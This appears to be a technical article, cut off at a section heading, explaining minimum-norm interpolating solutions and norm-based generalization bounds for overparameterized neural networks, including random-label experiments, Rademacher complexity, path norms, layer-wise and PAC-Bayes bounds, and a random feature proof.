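# Minimum-Norm Interpolating Solutions and Norm-Based Explanations of Generalization in Overparameterized Networks

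## Exact fits, weight norms and the generalization puzzle

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them to make the function match a set of examples. Modern networks often have more weights than examples. Many settings of the weights then match the examples perfectly but give different outputs for inputs outside the training set. A minimum-norm interpolating solution is the perfect match whose weights have the smallest norm, which is a measure of the size of a list of numbers. Theorists study these solutions because they conjecture that large networks predict well because training tends to end at perfect matches with small weights, and small weights keep a function simple. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces* (2026) calls this conjecture "one influential explanation". The evidence for it is mixed.

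### Training loss, population risk and the gap

A training set consists of n pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), where each xᵢ is an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and yᵢ is the correct answer for it. A loss function scores a single prediction, for example by half the squared difference between prediction and answer, or by 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. The training loss, or empirical risk, is the average score over the n training pairs. The population risk is the average score over new pairs from the same source. Practitioners cannot compute it without the whole source, so they estimate it on a test set kept out of training. The generalization gap is the population risk minus the training loss.

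These definitions assume that training pairs and new pairs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, but say that the puzzle over generalization is not about this assumption.

An interpolating solution is a setting of the parameters that fits every training example exactly. Its training loss is zero, so its generalization gap equals its population risk. A model is overparameterized when it has enough parameters to fit the training data exactly in many ways. All of these fits have the same training loss, so training loss cannot be used to choose among them.

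### The random-label experiment

The obvious way to predict the generalization gap is to count parameters. A function with many parameters can fit the accidents of a sample, and classical theory formalizes this intuition with bounds based on an architecture's capacity, roughly the largest number of inputs that it can label in every possible way. For networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs, which pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise), *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) gives the capacity as roughly the depth times the number of weights. Once the weights outnumber the examples, a bound of this kind is too weak to be useful.

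Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave a concrete example of this failure in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. They trained a small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, with 1,649,402 parameters and no penalty on the weights. The network fitted all 50,000 training labels and classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same architecture with the same settings. It again fitted all 50,000 labels, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about chance for ten classes.

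The learning-rate schedule stayed the same, and training time grew only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without retuning. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels, test error rose steadily with that fraction, but the networks still fitted the corrupted training set perfectly.

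The generalization gap on CIFAR-10 was about 14 percentage points with true labels and about 90 with random ones. The two runs used the same images, number of examples, number of parameters and optimizer, so any bound that depends only on those quantities is the same for both. The bound must be at least about 90 points to hold for the random labels, so it cannot explain why the gap with true labels is only about 14. In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, a republication of the same work, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) state the general rule that a quantity that is equal on natural and randomized data cannot be a good measure of generalization.

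Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the experiment also rules out a possible defence of the classical account, which is that training never reaches most of the functions an architecture can express, so the relevant class is much smaller than the parameter count suggests. If training could reach only a small class of simple functions, that class would contain nothing that matches 50,000 random labels, and training error would have been high. The classical theorems remain true, because large capacity only removes the guarantee of a small gap, and a network can have a small gap without a guarantee. But an explanation has to identify a difference between the two trained networks, and the size of their weights is a candidate.

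Much simpler networks than Inception can also memorize their training data. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any n outputs on n distinct inputs of dimension d. They project the inputs onto n distinct points on a line, set one unit to switch on just before each point, and then solve for the output weights one at a time, starting from the first point. For their CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this comes to about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in their Inception network.

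Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also memorize. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), they stored between 3.5 and 3.6 bits per parameter, and every model with enough capacity memorized small data sets completely. The figure varies with the set-up. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a different family of transformers stored about 0.78 bits per parameter when trained on random labels, though it too appeared to memorize nearly every label on small data sets. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), larger models needed fewer presentations to memorize random binary sequences, and large ones could do so after a single presentation. A model can fit random data exactly only while the data stay below its storage capacity.

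### Choosing among exact fits by size

The l2 norm of a weight vector w = (w₁, …, wₚ) is its ordinary length, ‖w‖₂ = √(w₁² + … + wₚ²). The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |wₚ|. Because of the squaring, one large weight raises the l2 norm more than several small weights with the same total size, so preferring a small l2 norm tends to spread a task over many modest weights. Preferring a small l1 norm more often sets some weights to zero.

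In a linear model, where the prediction for an input x is the weighted sum w·x, the smallest exact fit in the l2 norm has a formula. Stack the n training inputs as the rows of a matrix X with p columns, and put the answers in a vector y. A weight vector fits exactly when Xw = y. If p exceeds n and the inputs are linearly independent, infinitely many weight vectors do so, and the one with the smallest l2 norm is

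ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

The matrix Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of X. Multiplying the formula by X gives y, which confirms the fit. The solution ŵ also has the smallest l2 norm of any exact fit. Any other exact fit has the form ŵ + v, where v ≠ 0. Since both fit the data, Xv = 0, so v changes no prediction on the training data and is perpendicular to every training input. But ŵ is a weighted sum of training inputs, so v is perpendicular to ŵ as well, and Pythagoras gives ‖ŵ + v‖² = ‖ŵ‖² + ‖v‖², which is larger than ‖ŵ‖².

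It can also add error. A lemma in *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (2026) concerns linear regression with n and p both large and their ratio fixed below one. If v comes from a perturbation in a random direction, the expected error on new data grows with the squared distance from ŵ. This result depends on the direction being random, because a well-chosen v could reduce the error.

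A case with two weights and one training point shows what is at stake. Let x = (1, 2) and y = 5. The exact fits are all the pairs with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, which form a line in the plane. Here XXᵀ = 1² + 2² = 5, so the formula gives ŵ = (1, 2) × (1/5) × 5 = (1, 2). Every other exact fit is (1, 2) plus some multiple of (2, −1). Three of them:

| Exact fit | l2 norm | l1 norm | Prediction for the new input (1, 0) |
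|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2.24 | 3 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Of all the vectors on the line, (1, 2) has the smallest l2 norm and (0, 2.5) the smallest l1 norm. The training point gives no way to choose between their predictions. The l1 choice is right if the true answer depends only on the second coordinate, but if it depends only on the first, both small-norm choices are wrong and the largest vector in the table is correct. Preferring a small norm, whether l1 or l2, therefore assumes something about the data.

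The prediction also depends on the units. Suppose someone records the first coordinate in millimetres instead of centimetres, so that the training input becomes (10, 2) and the new input (10, 0). The smallest l2 fit is now about (0.48, 0.10), and its prediction for the same new input is 4.8 instead of 1. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out more generally that a norm is always low in some particular parametrization, and that the choice of parametrization is part of the assumption.

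Zhang and colleagues found a version of this problem on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They computed minimum-norm exact fits with a kernel method, which is a linear model on a very large set of derived features. The fit on raw pixels had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. Applying a wavelet transform to the images first raised the norm to 390 but lowered the error to 0.6%. They concluded that the minimum norm is "only a very small piece of the generalization story". However, the two fits used different features, so the comparison doesn't show whether a larger norm hurts generalization when the features stay fixed.

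A network is not linear in its weights and in general has no such formula, but the definition still applies. *The Generalization Error of the Minimum-norm Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (E, Ma and Wu, 2021) takes a function with the smallest norm among those in a model class that fit all n points, and uses a different norm for each kind of model. For the random feature model, a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, the pseudoinverse formula applies with the first layer's outputs in place of the raw inputs.

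### Where the idea came from

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step, was in use before there was a good explanation of why it helps. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, proved that in a linear network it picks the smallest weight vector that solves the learning problem, and so suppresses weight components irrelevant to the task.

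Sample-size results in the 1990s called for at least as many examples as weights, up to a constant factor, although networks often did well with far fewer. *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (Bartlett, 1998) gave a guarantee for nonlinear networks that depends on the size of the weights instead. It applies to a two-layer network of sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, when the absolute weights at each unit add up to at most A. With d inputs and n examples, the probability of a wrong classification is at most an error estimate from the training set plus a term of order A³√((log d)/n), leaving out some logarithmic factors. This term does not depend on the number of hidden units, but doubling A multiplies it by eight, and offsetting that increase takes 64 times as many examples.

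Depth makes the dependence on A much steeper. Bartlett's conference version, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, gives the exponent as ℓ(ℓ+1)/2 for a network of ℓ layers, or 55 for ten layers. Bartlett offered the result as a plausible explanation of practice if networks in applications have small weights, but did not claim to have shown that they do. The theorem also requires bounded units, so it does not apply to ReLU networks.

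Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, then proposed that training itself keeps the weights small. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of increasing width to convergence, without any penalty on the weights. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error, but test error kept falling as the networks grew wider. This pattern is part of what researchers later named double descent. To rule out the possibility that wider networks simply represented the true rule more closely, they relabelled the images with the predictions of a small trained network, which had 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, so that a small network could represent the rule exactly. Test error still fell with width, even after they randomized 5% of the labels.

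They conjectured that optimization leads toward exact fits of low complexity, perhaps low norm, and that extra units help by making exact fits of even lower complexity available. They argued partly by analogy with matrix factorization, which is a two-layer network without the nonlinearity. In matrix factorization, limiting the norm of the factors often works better than limiting their number. They said they did not know what the hidden measure of complexity was for real networks.

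### The three links in a norm explanation

Three years later Neyshabur and colleagues set out what any such measure must do. Applied to norms, their requirements come to three claims:

1. A small norm implies a small generalization gap.
2. Real data admit exact fits with a small norm.
3. Training finds those fits.

If any of these three claims fails, the norm does not explain why a trained network generalizes. Random labels show how the explanation should work by challenging the second claim. If no small-norm function fits 50,000 random labels, the explanation is consistent with the large generalization gap that Zhang and colleagues observed, even though the architecture is unchanged.

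Most of the mathematics concerns whether a low norm implies a small generalization gap. It includes upper bounds such as Bartlett's, exact error calculations for models simple enough to solve, and theorems about what whole families of bounds cannot achieve. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem they know of ties an individual model's low norm to generalization. The bounds cover all functions below some norm at once, and the trained network's norm only determines which norm limit to use. This description is fair, but a guarantee for every function below the limit does include the trained one. Their further objection, that such bounds are typically vacuous for interpolating networks, is harder to answer. Some measurements also cast doubt on the link. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), many norm-based measures correlated negatively with generalization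 when the optimizer injected randomness. Such correlations can make the link look stronger or weaker than it is, so experiments that deliberately change the norm provide separate evidence.

Proofs usually assume that the data admit small-norm exact fits, but whether real data do is an empirical question. E and colleagues assume that the function behind the data has a finite norm in a suitable space. They show that, for a wide enough random feature model, the minimum-norm exact fit has at most twice that norm, after scaling for width, and that its population risk falls at least as fast as 1/√n, up to constants. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) likewise assumes that a network with bounded weight norms can express the data. Neyshabur and colleagues measured norms directly by training VGG, another image-recognition network, to zero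 training error on parts of CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. They compared four norms, each adjusted for the margin, which is how far the score of the right class exceeds the others. All four were higher for random labels, and the difference widened as the training set grew. This is encouraging, but training may not have found the smallest-norm exact fits, and the norms for true labels could be lower than those for random labels yet still too large to give a useful bound.

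The claim about training needs both theorems about algorithms and measurements of where real runs end. In the linear case, stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, changes w at each step by a multiple of one training input. If a run starts from zero, w is therefore always a weighted sum of training inputs, and the only exact fit of that form is ŵ. Beyond the linear case, the results come with conditions. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) says that such methods "often" converge to particular minimum-norm solutions, given a suitable starting point. In grokking, a network starts to predict new data well only long after it has fitted the training set. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) reviews existing explanations, including one in which weight decay keeps slowly reducing the norm. If so, a network can fit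 its data exactly and still be far from the minimum-norm fit.

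## How a small norm limits the generalization gap

Proofs that a small norm implies a small generalization gap replace the parameter count with another measure of how rich a set of functions is, then show that limiting the norm keeps this measure small.

### Matching random signs

Suppose someone labels the n training inputs by tossing a coin for each, +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The labels carry no information about the inputs, so a function can agree with them only by accident. The Rademacher complexity of a set of functions, or class, is the average agreement that the best function in the class achieves:

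Rad(F) = E [ max over f in F of (1/n)(ε₁f(x₁) + … + εₙf(xₙ)) ].

Here ε₁, …, εₙ are the coin tosses and E is the average over them. The best function can differ from one set of tosses to the next. A class with one function has complexity 0, because its agreements and disagreements cancel on average. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 has complexity 1. Inception's complexity must be close to 1 when its weights can take any values, since it fitted 50,000 random labels. A limit on the norm removes functions from the class, so it can only lower the complexity.

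A standard theorem turns this number into a bound on the gap. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every function in the class satisfies

population risk ≤ training loss + 2 Rad(losses) + 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Rad(losses) is the Rademacher complexity of the losses that the functions produce on the sample. The last term allows for an unlucky sample and is about 0.05 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) starts its analysis of deep networks from a version of this theorem for classifiers. The theorem is a uniform convergence bound, which means that it holds for all functions in the class at once. The proof needs such a bound because training picks its function after seeing the data.

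The random signs come from imagining a second sample of n fresh pairs, whose average loss stands in for the population risk. The gap is then roughly the difference between the two samples' average losses. Both samples come from the same source, so swapping the i-th fresh pair with the i-th training pair does not change the distribution of this difference. If a coin toss decides each swap, each term in the difference gets a random sign. Splitting the signed sum into its fresh and training parts gives two copies of the Rademacher complexity, hence the factor of 2.

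### Linear functions

For linear functions the calculation is short. Take all functions w·x with ‖w‖₂ ≤ B, and suppose every input satisfies ‖x‖₂ ≤ R. The agreement with the coin tosses becomes a single product:

(1/n)(ε₁w·x₁ + … + εₙw·xₙ) = (1/n) w·s, where s = ε₁x₁ + … + εₙxₙ.

The best w has length B and points in the same direction as s, so the largest agreement is B‖s‖₂/n. The vector s is the end point of a random walk with n steps, each of length at most R. Its squared length is the sum of the ‖xᵢ‖² plus cross terms εᵢεⱼ xᵢ·xⱼ, and the cross terms average to zero because the tosses are independent. The average of ‖s‖₂² is therefore at most nR², and the average of ‖s‖₂ is at most R√n. This gives

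Rad ≤ BR/√n.

With B = 10, R = 1 and n = 10,000, the complexity is at most 10/100 = 0.1. If the loss never changes faster than the prediction, the losses are no more complex than the predictions, and the theorem limits the gap to 2 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.25.

The bound does not depend on the number of parameters. It is the same for a weight vector with a hundred coordinates as for one with a billion, provided the limits on their norms and inputs are the same. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, take this linear result as the model for what a theory of networks should achieve. The dependence on the norm is also mild. Doubling B requires four times as many examples to keep the same bound, compared with 64 times in Bartlett's 1998 guarantee for sigmoid networks. The minimum-norm exact fit has the best bound of any exact fit because its B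 is the smallest.

Every bound of this kind requires B to be fixed before seeing the data, but the norm of a trained model is known only after training. The usual remedy is to apply the theorem with B = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, dividing the failure probability δ among these values, and then use the smallest value above the trained norm. That value is at most twice the trained norm if the norm is above 1. Dividing δ adds a small logarithmic term to the bound.

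### Why classifiers need the norm divided by the margin

The linear bound does not apply directly to the error rate. Dividing all the weights of a linear classifier by 100 makes the norm 100 times smaller but leaves every label unchanged. If the norm alone could bound the error rate, this rescaling would give every classifier an excellent guarantee. Neyshabur and colleagues pointed out in their 2017 comparison of norms that the zero-one loss does not depend on the scale of the output, and that a norm is meaningful only relative to that scale.

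A large margin alone does not limit the generalization gap either. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) considers a bound that shrinks as the margin γ grows and contains no norm. Such a bound cannot be valid, because scaling up the weights can make the margin arbitrarily large without changing any classification.

The ratio of norm to margin avoids both problems. In a ten-layer ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The margin and the product of the ten layer norms both grow by that factor, so their ratio stays the same. For a two-class linear classifier, the margin divided by ‖w‖₂ is the distance from the input to the decision boundary.

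The ratio enters the proof when the ramp loss replaces the zero-one loss. The ramp loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer with margin at least γ, and falls linearly in between. It is never below the zero-one loss, so a bound on it also bounds the error rate. Its slope is at most 1/γ in size, so the losses are at most 1/γ times as complex as the scores. For linear classifiers with two classes, this bounds the complexity of the losses by BR/(γ√n). However, the training loss now counts correct answers with a margin below γ as partial errors.

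Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random ones. The raw margins of the two networks looked similar, but after the researchers divided them by a norm-based complexity and the size of the inputs, the margins under random labels were clearly smaller. The researchers also tracked the product of the layers' spectral norms, where a matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. This product correlated closely with the generalization gap, while the l2 norm of all the weights did not. The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed that growth. The normalized margins were less reliable for comparing datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they looked as small as on CIFAR-10 with random labels.

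### Two layers and the path norm

A two-layer ReLU network with h hidden units computes

f(x) = a₁σ(u₁·x) + … + aₕσ(uₕ·x),

where σ is the ReLU, uⱼ holds the weights into unit j and aⱼ is the weight out of it. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, introduced a norm suited to this structure. The path norm multiplies the absolute weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the results. For two layers it is

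φ = |a₁|‖u₁‖₁ + … + |aₕ|‖uₕ‖₁.

A unit with incoming weights 1 and 2 and outgoing weight 3 has two paths, which contribute 3 and 6 to the path norm. Multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 doesn't change the function, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. The path norm stays at 9, but the sum of squared weights rises from 14 to about 500. Similarly, a huge weight into a unit with no outgoing connection adds nothing to the path norm, which makes sense because that unit doesn't affect the output.

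The proof uses the same freedom to rescale. Adjust every unit so that its incoming weights have l1 norm 1, and the absolute outgoing weights then add up to φ. The network is now a weighted sum of standardized ReLUs, and such a sum cannot agree with the coin tosses more than φ times as well as the best single ReLU. The number of hidden units drops out at this step. Removing the remaining ReLU costs a factor of at most 2 and leaves a linear function with l1 norm 1. This function can do no better than the best single input coordinate, taken with either sign. If there are D coordinates, each at most 1 in absolute value, the 2015 bound for two layers is

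Rad ≤ 4φ√(ln(2D)/n).

For 28-by-28 images (D = 784), a path norm of 10 and 60,000 examples, this comes to 0.44. Ten times as many pixels would raise it only to 0.51, and widening the hidden layer would not raise it if the path norm stayed at 10.

### Deep networks, one layer at a time

For a deep network the standard method is to peel off layers from the top. Let W₁, …, W_d be the weight matrices of a network with d layers and a single output, and let g(x) be the signal just before the last ReLU. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For any set of coin tosses, the argument from the linear case gives

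|(1/n) Σ εᵢW_dσ(g(xᵢ))| ≤ ‖W_d‖_F × ‖(1/n) Σ εᵢσ(g(xᵢ))‖₂.

The top layer has become a number in front. After taking the maximum over all networks in the class and averaging over the tosses, the proof removes σ at the cost of a factor of 2. What remains has the same form with one layer fewer, so the step can be repeated down to the inputs. The result is

Rad ≤ 2^d × ‖W₁‖_F × … × ‖W_d‖_F × R/√n.

The bound does not depend explicitly on width, but it grows exponentially with depth. For a ten-layer network, the factor 2^d is 1,024 even if every layer has Frobenius norm 1.

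Golowich and colleagues argue that this factor cannot reflect real complexity in every case. They consider a network with a single unit in each layer. At any depth, it computes only one ReLU of a linear function, scaled by the product of the weights, so its complexity cannot depend on depth. For general ReLU networks, they remove most of the factor by applying an exponential function to the agreement before peeling and undoing it with a logarithm at the end. Each layer still contributes a factor of 2, but the factors now multiply inside the logarithm, which turns 2^d into d × ln 2. After tuning, the depth factor is √(2 ln 2 × d) + 1, which for ten layers is 4.7 instead of 1,024.

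Bartlett and colleagues used spectral norms in place of Frobenius norms. They count how many networks it takes to approximate every network in the class to a given accuracy. An error in one layer grows by at most a factor of the spectral norm of each later layer, so the product of spectral norms determines how fine the approximation has to be. Their bound multiplies this product by a correction and divides by the margin. The correction adds up, over the layers, how far each matrix is from stretching only one direction. Golowich and colleagues point out that for a network of depth d, the correction is never below d^(3/2) when the bound measures weights by their distance from zero.

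| Bound | Norm of each layer | Factor for depth | Value at ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues (2015) | Frobenius | 2^d | 1,024 |
| Bartlett and colleagues (2017) | Spectral | At least d^(3/2) | At least 32 |
| Golowich and colleagues (2017) | Frobenius | √(2 ln 2 × d) + 1 | 4.7 |

The last column does not rank the bounds, because the two norms can be very different. In a network of ten layers that each copy 100 numbers unchanged, each matrix has spectral norm 1 but Frobenius norm 10. The product of Frobenius norms is 10¹⁰, so the milder depth factor hardly matters. The product of spectral norms is 1, and the correction is about 3,200. Bartlett and colleagues can lower the correction by measuring each matrix's distance from a reference matrix chosen in advance. If the reference is the copying matrix, the correction is zero. They recommend this choice for residual networks,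 whose layers add a change to their input.

Golowich and colleagues prove that if only the spectral norms are limited, the complexity of the network class can grow with the square root of the width, so a bound based on spectral norms needs some correction. They also give a bound with no explicit dependence on depth or width, but it requires a limit on the ratio of the product of Frobenius norms to the product of spectral norms. This bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of examples, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples, compared with four times as many for a bound that shrinks as n^(−1/2).

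### The product of layer norms in practice

All three deep bounds contain a product over layers, which is very large for realistic norms. Suppose ten layers each have spectral norm 3, the inputs have norm at most 1, the margin is 1, and there are 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10. The product is 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Dividing by √50,000, which is about 224, gives 264, and the depth correction of at least 32 raises this to more than 8,000. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing the bound to 1 would require about 3.5 trillion examples.

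The product of Frobenius norms can also grow exponentially with depth. Golowich and colleagues call their assumption of a bounded product "quite restrictive in practice" and note that a norm of 2 in every layer brings back a factor of 2^d. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix reaches that norm when its weights have a typical size of only 0.002.

A large margin could offset a large product, but trained networks seldom have margins on that scale. The product describes a worst case in which every layer stretches its input by the maximum factor. This happens only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction that the next layer stretches most, and real signals usually grow much less.

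In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) computed a norm bound, with all its constants, for two trained networks. Galanti and colleagues had published the bound in 2023 for networks with sparse connections, such as convolutional networks. For a convolutional network with a test error of 0.50% on MNIST, the bound on the error rate was 3.14 million, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. For a ResNet18 with a test error of 5.84% on CIFAR-10, it was 3.8 × 10¹⁹. Bazinet and colleagues attribute these values to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which keeps increasing the weight norms. Their own bounds, which do not rely on norms, were below 1 for both networks.

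Any bound that uses only the norm of each layer must depend on the product of those norms. Golowich and colleagues constructed networks showing that a class defined by limits on each layer's norm can have a Rademacher complexity proportional to that product. Limiting the total norm of all the weights, the quantity that weight decay penalizes, does not solve the problem either, since Neyshabur and colleagues proved in 2015 that the number of examples needed can still grow exponentially with depth. They left open how many examples classification needs, because their lower bound grows much more slowly with the product than their upper bound.

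### Refinements from 2025 and 2026

Recent work therefore adds information about trained networks beyond the layer norms, such as rank, the number of independent directions in a matrix's output. Training often produces matrices that are close to low rank, meaning they stretch a few directions strongly and shrink the rest almost to zero. In *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) derive a bound that accounts for this using each matrix's singular values, which are its stretching factors along perpendicular directions. They raise the singular values to a power p between 0 and 2 and add them up. At p = 2 the sum is the squared Frobenius norm, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the rank. The same p controls how much the product of spectral norms affects the bound, and at p = 0 the product has no effect. The bound holds for every p at once, so its user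 can choose the best value for each layer after training.

At p = 0, the number of examples required grows as width × rank × depth², compared with width² × depth² for a bound that counts parameters. For a width of 1,000 and a rank of 10, this is a hundred times fewer examples, but with ten layers the formula still gives a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Another version of the bound replaces part of the product of norms with the largest signal that reaches each layer on the training data, which removes some of the worst-case growth.

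In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the bounds of Ledent and colleagues grew more slowly with width than earlier bounds. These comparisons leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show trends rather than valid limits on the error. For CIFAR-10, Ledent and colleagues also held the spectral norm of every layer at 1 during training. Even then, the best p for convolutional layers was often 0, so the bound made little use of norms there. They acknowledge that their bounds are vacuous for large networks unless aggressively optimized.

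PAC-Bayes bounds compare two distributions over a network's weights, one fixed before training and the other made by adding random noise to the trained weights. The bound is larger when the distributions are further apart, and adding more noise brings them closer together. The bound applies to the noisy network, but it also holds for the trained network without noise if the noise usually changes no output by more than a quarter of the margin. The layers amplify the noise, so the product of their spectral norms limits how much noise the network can tolerate.

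Earlier bounds of this type mostly used equal noise in all directions. In *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) allow more noise in directions that barely affect the output and choose the amounts to make the bound small. One choice, for networks with few classes, replaces a factor for width with the number of classes. For ten layers of width 1,000 and ten classes, this makes the bound about 30 times smaller, ignoring constants. The simplest choice, with noise that varies only between layers, gives a looser bound than the older result for wide networks. Every version still contains a product over layers, and the main text reports no numerical values for trained networks.

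Neither refinement comes with a bound below 1 for a deep network when all constants are included. Ledent and colleagues mention an exception for shallow networks. In 2022 Biggs and Guedj proved PAC-Bayes bounds for two-layer networks that depend mainly on Frobenius norms, have no extra factor for width and fall below 1 in various cases. These bounds apply only to two smooth alternatives to the ReLU, and they use the training error averaged over noisy versions of the network.

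### A sufficient condition, not a cause

A norm-based upper bound guarantees a small generalization gap when the norm is small relative to the margin and the number of examples, however many parameters the model has. But a large norm does not imply a large gap. For example, we can add two identical hidden units, each with incoming l1 norm 1, to any two-layer network and give them outgoing weights of 100 and −100. The two units cancel for every input, so the function and its gap stay the same, but the path norm rises by 200.

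Even a bound below 1 would not establish that a small norm causes a network to generalize. A bound of 0.25 is consistent with a gap of 0.02 or 0.2, and it doesn't explain why a network has one rather than the other. Some other property that is merely correlated with the norm, such as low rank or tolerance to noise, could be keeping the gap small.

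## Why proofs compare with the smallest-norm exact fit

A complexity bound is useful only for a network with a small norm, but it doesn't explain why we should expect the norm to be small. Theorists justify that expectation by comparing the solution with another, called a comparator, whose norm or loss is easier to control. Training doesn't have to produce the comparator, and nobody has to be able to compute it. Statistical proofs compare the minimum-norm exact fit with the true function behind the data, while optimization proofs compare the trained model with the minimum-norm exact fit.

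### The true function limits the norm

Suppose the labels contain no noise, so that yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) for some true function f* that the model can express. Then f* is itself an exact fit. The minimum-norm fit f̂ has the smallest norm of all exact fits, so

‖f̂‖ ≤ ‖f*‖.

This holds for every training set. Norm bounds require a limit B that does not depend on the sample, and ‖f*‖ meets that requirement.

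In the earlier example, the only training point is x = (1, 2) with y = 5, and the minimum-norm fit is (1, 2), with squared norm 5. If the true weights are (5, 0), a second noiseless example with input (1, 0) also has y = 5. Only (5, 0) fits both examples, so the minimum squared norm rises to 25. Adding an example cannot lower the minimum, because it can only rule out fits. The true weights fit every noiseless example, so the minimum squared norm never exceeds 25, whereas with random labels it has no such limit.

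The upper bound implies that if the true function has a small norm, the minimum-norm fit needs few examples to learn it. Practitioners can't compute the bound because they don't know the true function.

### The proof for random features

E and colleagues turned this argument into theorems for three kinds of model. The simplest is the random feature model,

f(x) = (1/m)(a₁φ₁(x) + … + aₘφₘ(x)).

The m features φⱼ are drawn at random from a fixed distribution and take values between −1 and 1. Training changes only the coefficients aⱼ. A finite set of random features usually cannot express f* exactly, so the one-line comparison fails, and the proof instead uses a model with infinitely many features as an intermediate step. In that model, the norm ‖f*‖ is the smallest possible root-mean-square value of the coefficients that produce f*.

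1. **Compare at infinite width.** Let K be the n by n matrix whose entry for inputs xᵢ and xⱼ is the average of φ(xᵢ)φ(xⱼ) over all possible features. The minimum-norm exact fit with infinitely many features has squared norm yᵀK⁻¹y. The true function is also an exact fit, so yᵀK⁻¹y ≤ ‖f*‖².

2. **Return to finite width.** With m features, a matrix Kₘ takes the place of K. Each of its entries averages m independent numbers, so it differs from the matching entry of K by an amount of order √((log n)/m). Together these differences can shift an eigenvalue by at most n times as much. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of K, which is close to zero when two inputs are nearly identical. If m ≥ 8n² ln(2n²/δ)/λ², then with probability at least 1 − δ the smallest eigenvalue of Kₘ is at least λ/2.

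3. **Bound the norm.** Let t be the root-mean-square coefficient of the minimum-norm fit with m features, so that t² = yᵀKₘ⁻¹y. Under the width condition, this exceeds yᵀK⁻¹y by at most t‖f*‖. Therefore t² ≤ ‖f*‖² + t‖f*‖, which implies t ≤ 1.62‖f*‖. The published lemma rounds this up to 2‖f*‖.

4. **Apply the complexity bound.** Set C = 2‖f*‖. The random-walk calculation for linear functions shows that the models with t ≤ C have Rademacher complexity of at most C/√n. Their outputs are at most C in size and the labels at most 1, so the loss, half the squared error, has slope at most C + 1 and never exceeds (C + 1)²/2.

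The training loss is zero, so the population risk of the minimum-norm fit is at most

2C(C + 1)/√n + 2(C + 1)²√(2 ln(2/δ)/n),

which is of order (‖f*‖² + 1)/√n. The norm appears squared because it raises both the complexity of the class and the slope of the loss.

The constants are large. With ‖f*‖ = 1, δ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.71, while a model that always predicts zero has a loss of at most 0.5. The bound falls below 0.5 only at about 20,000 examples. The width condition is even more demanding. Since λ cannot exceed 1, it requires at least 19 billion features for 10,000 examples.

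Some condition on width is necessary, though. E and colleagues point to experiments in which minimum-norm fits generalize very badly when a model has just enough parameters to fit its data. With barely more features than examples, Kₘ can be close to singular, which can make t² = yᵀKₘ⁻¹y huge even if ‖f*‖ is small.

### Two-layer and residual networks

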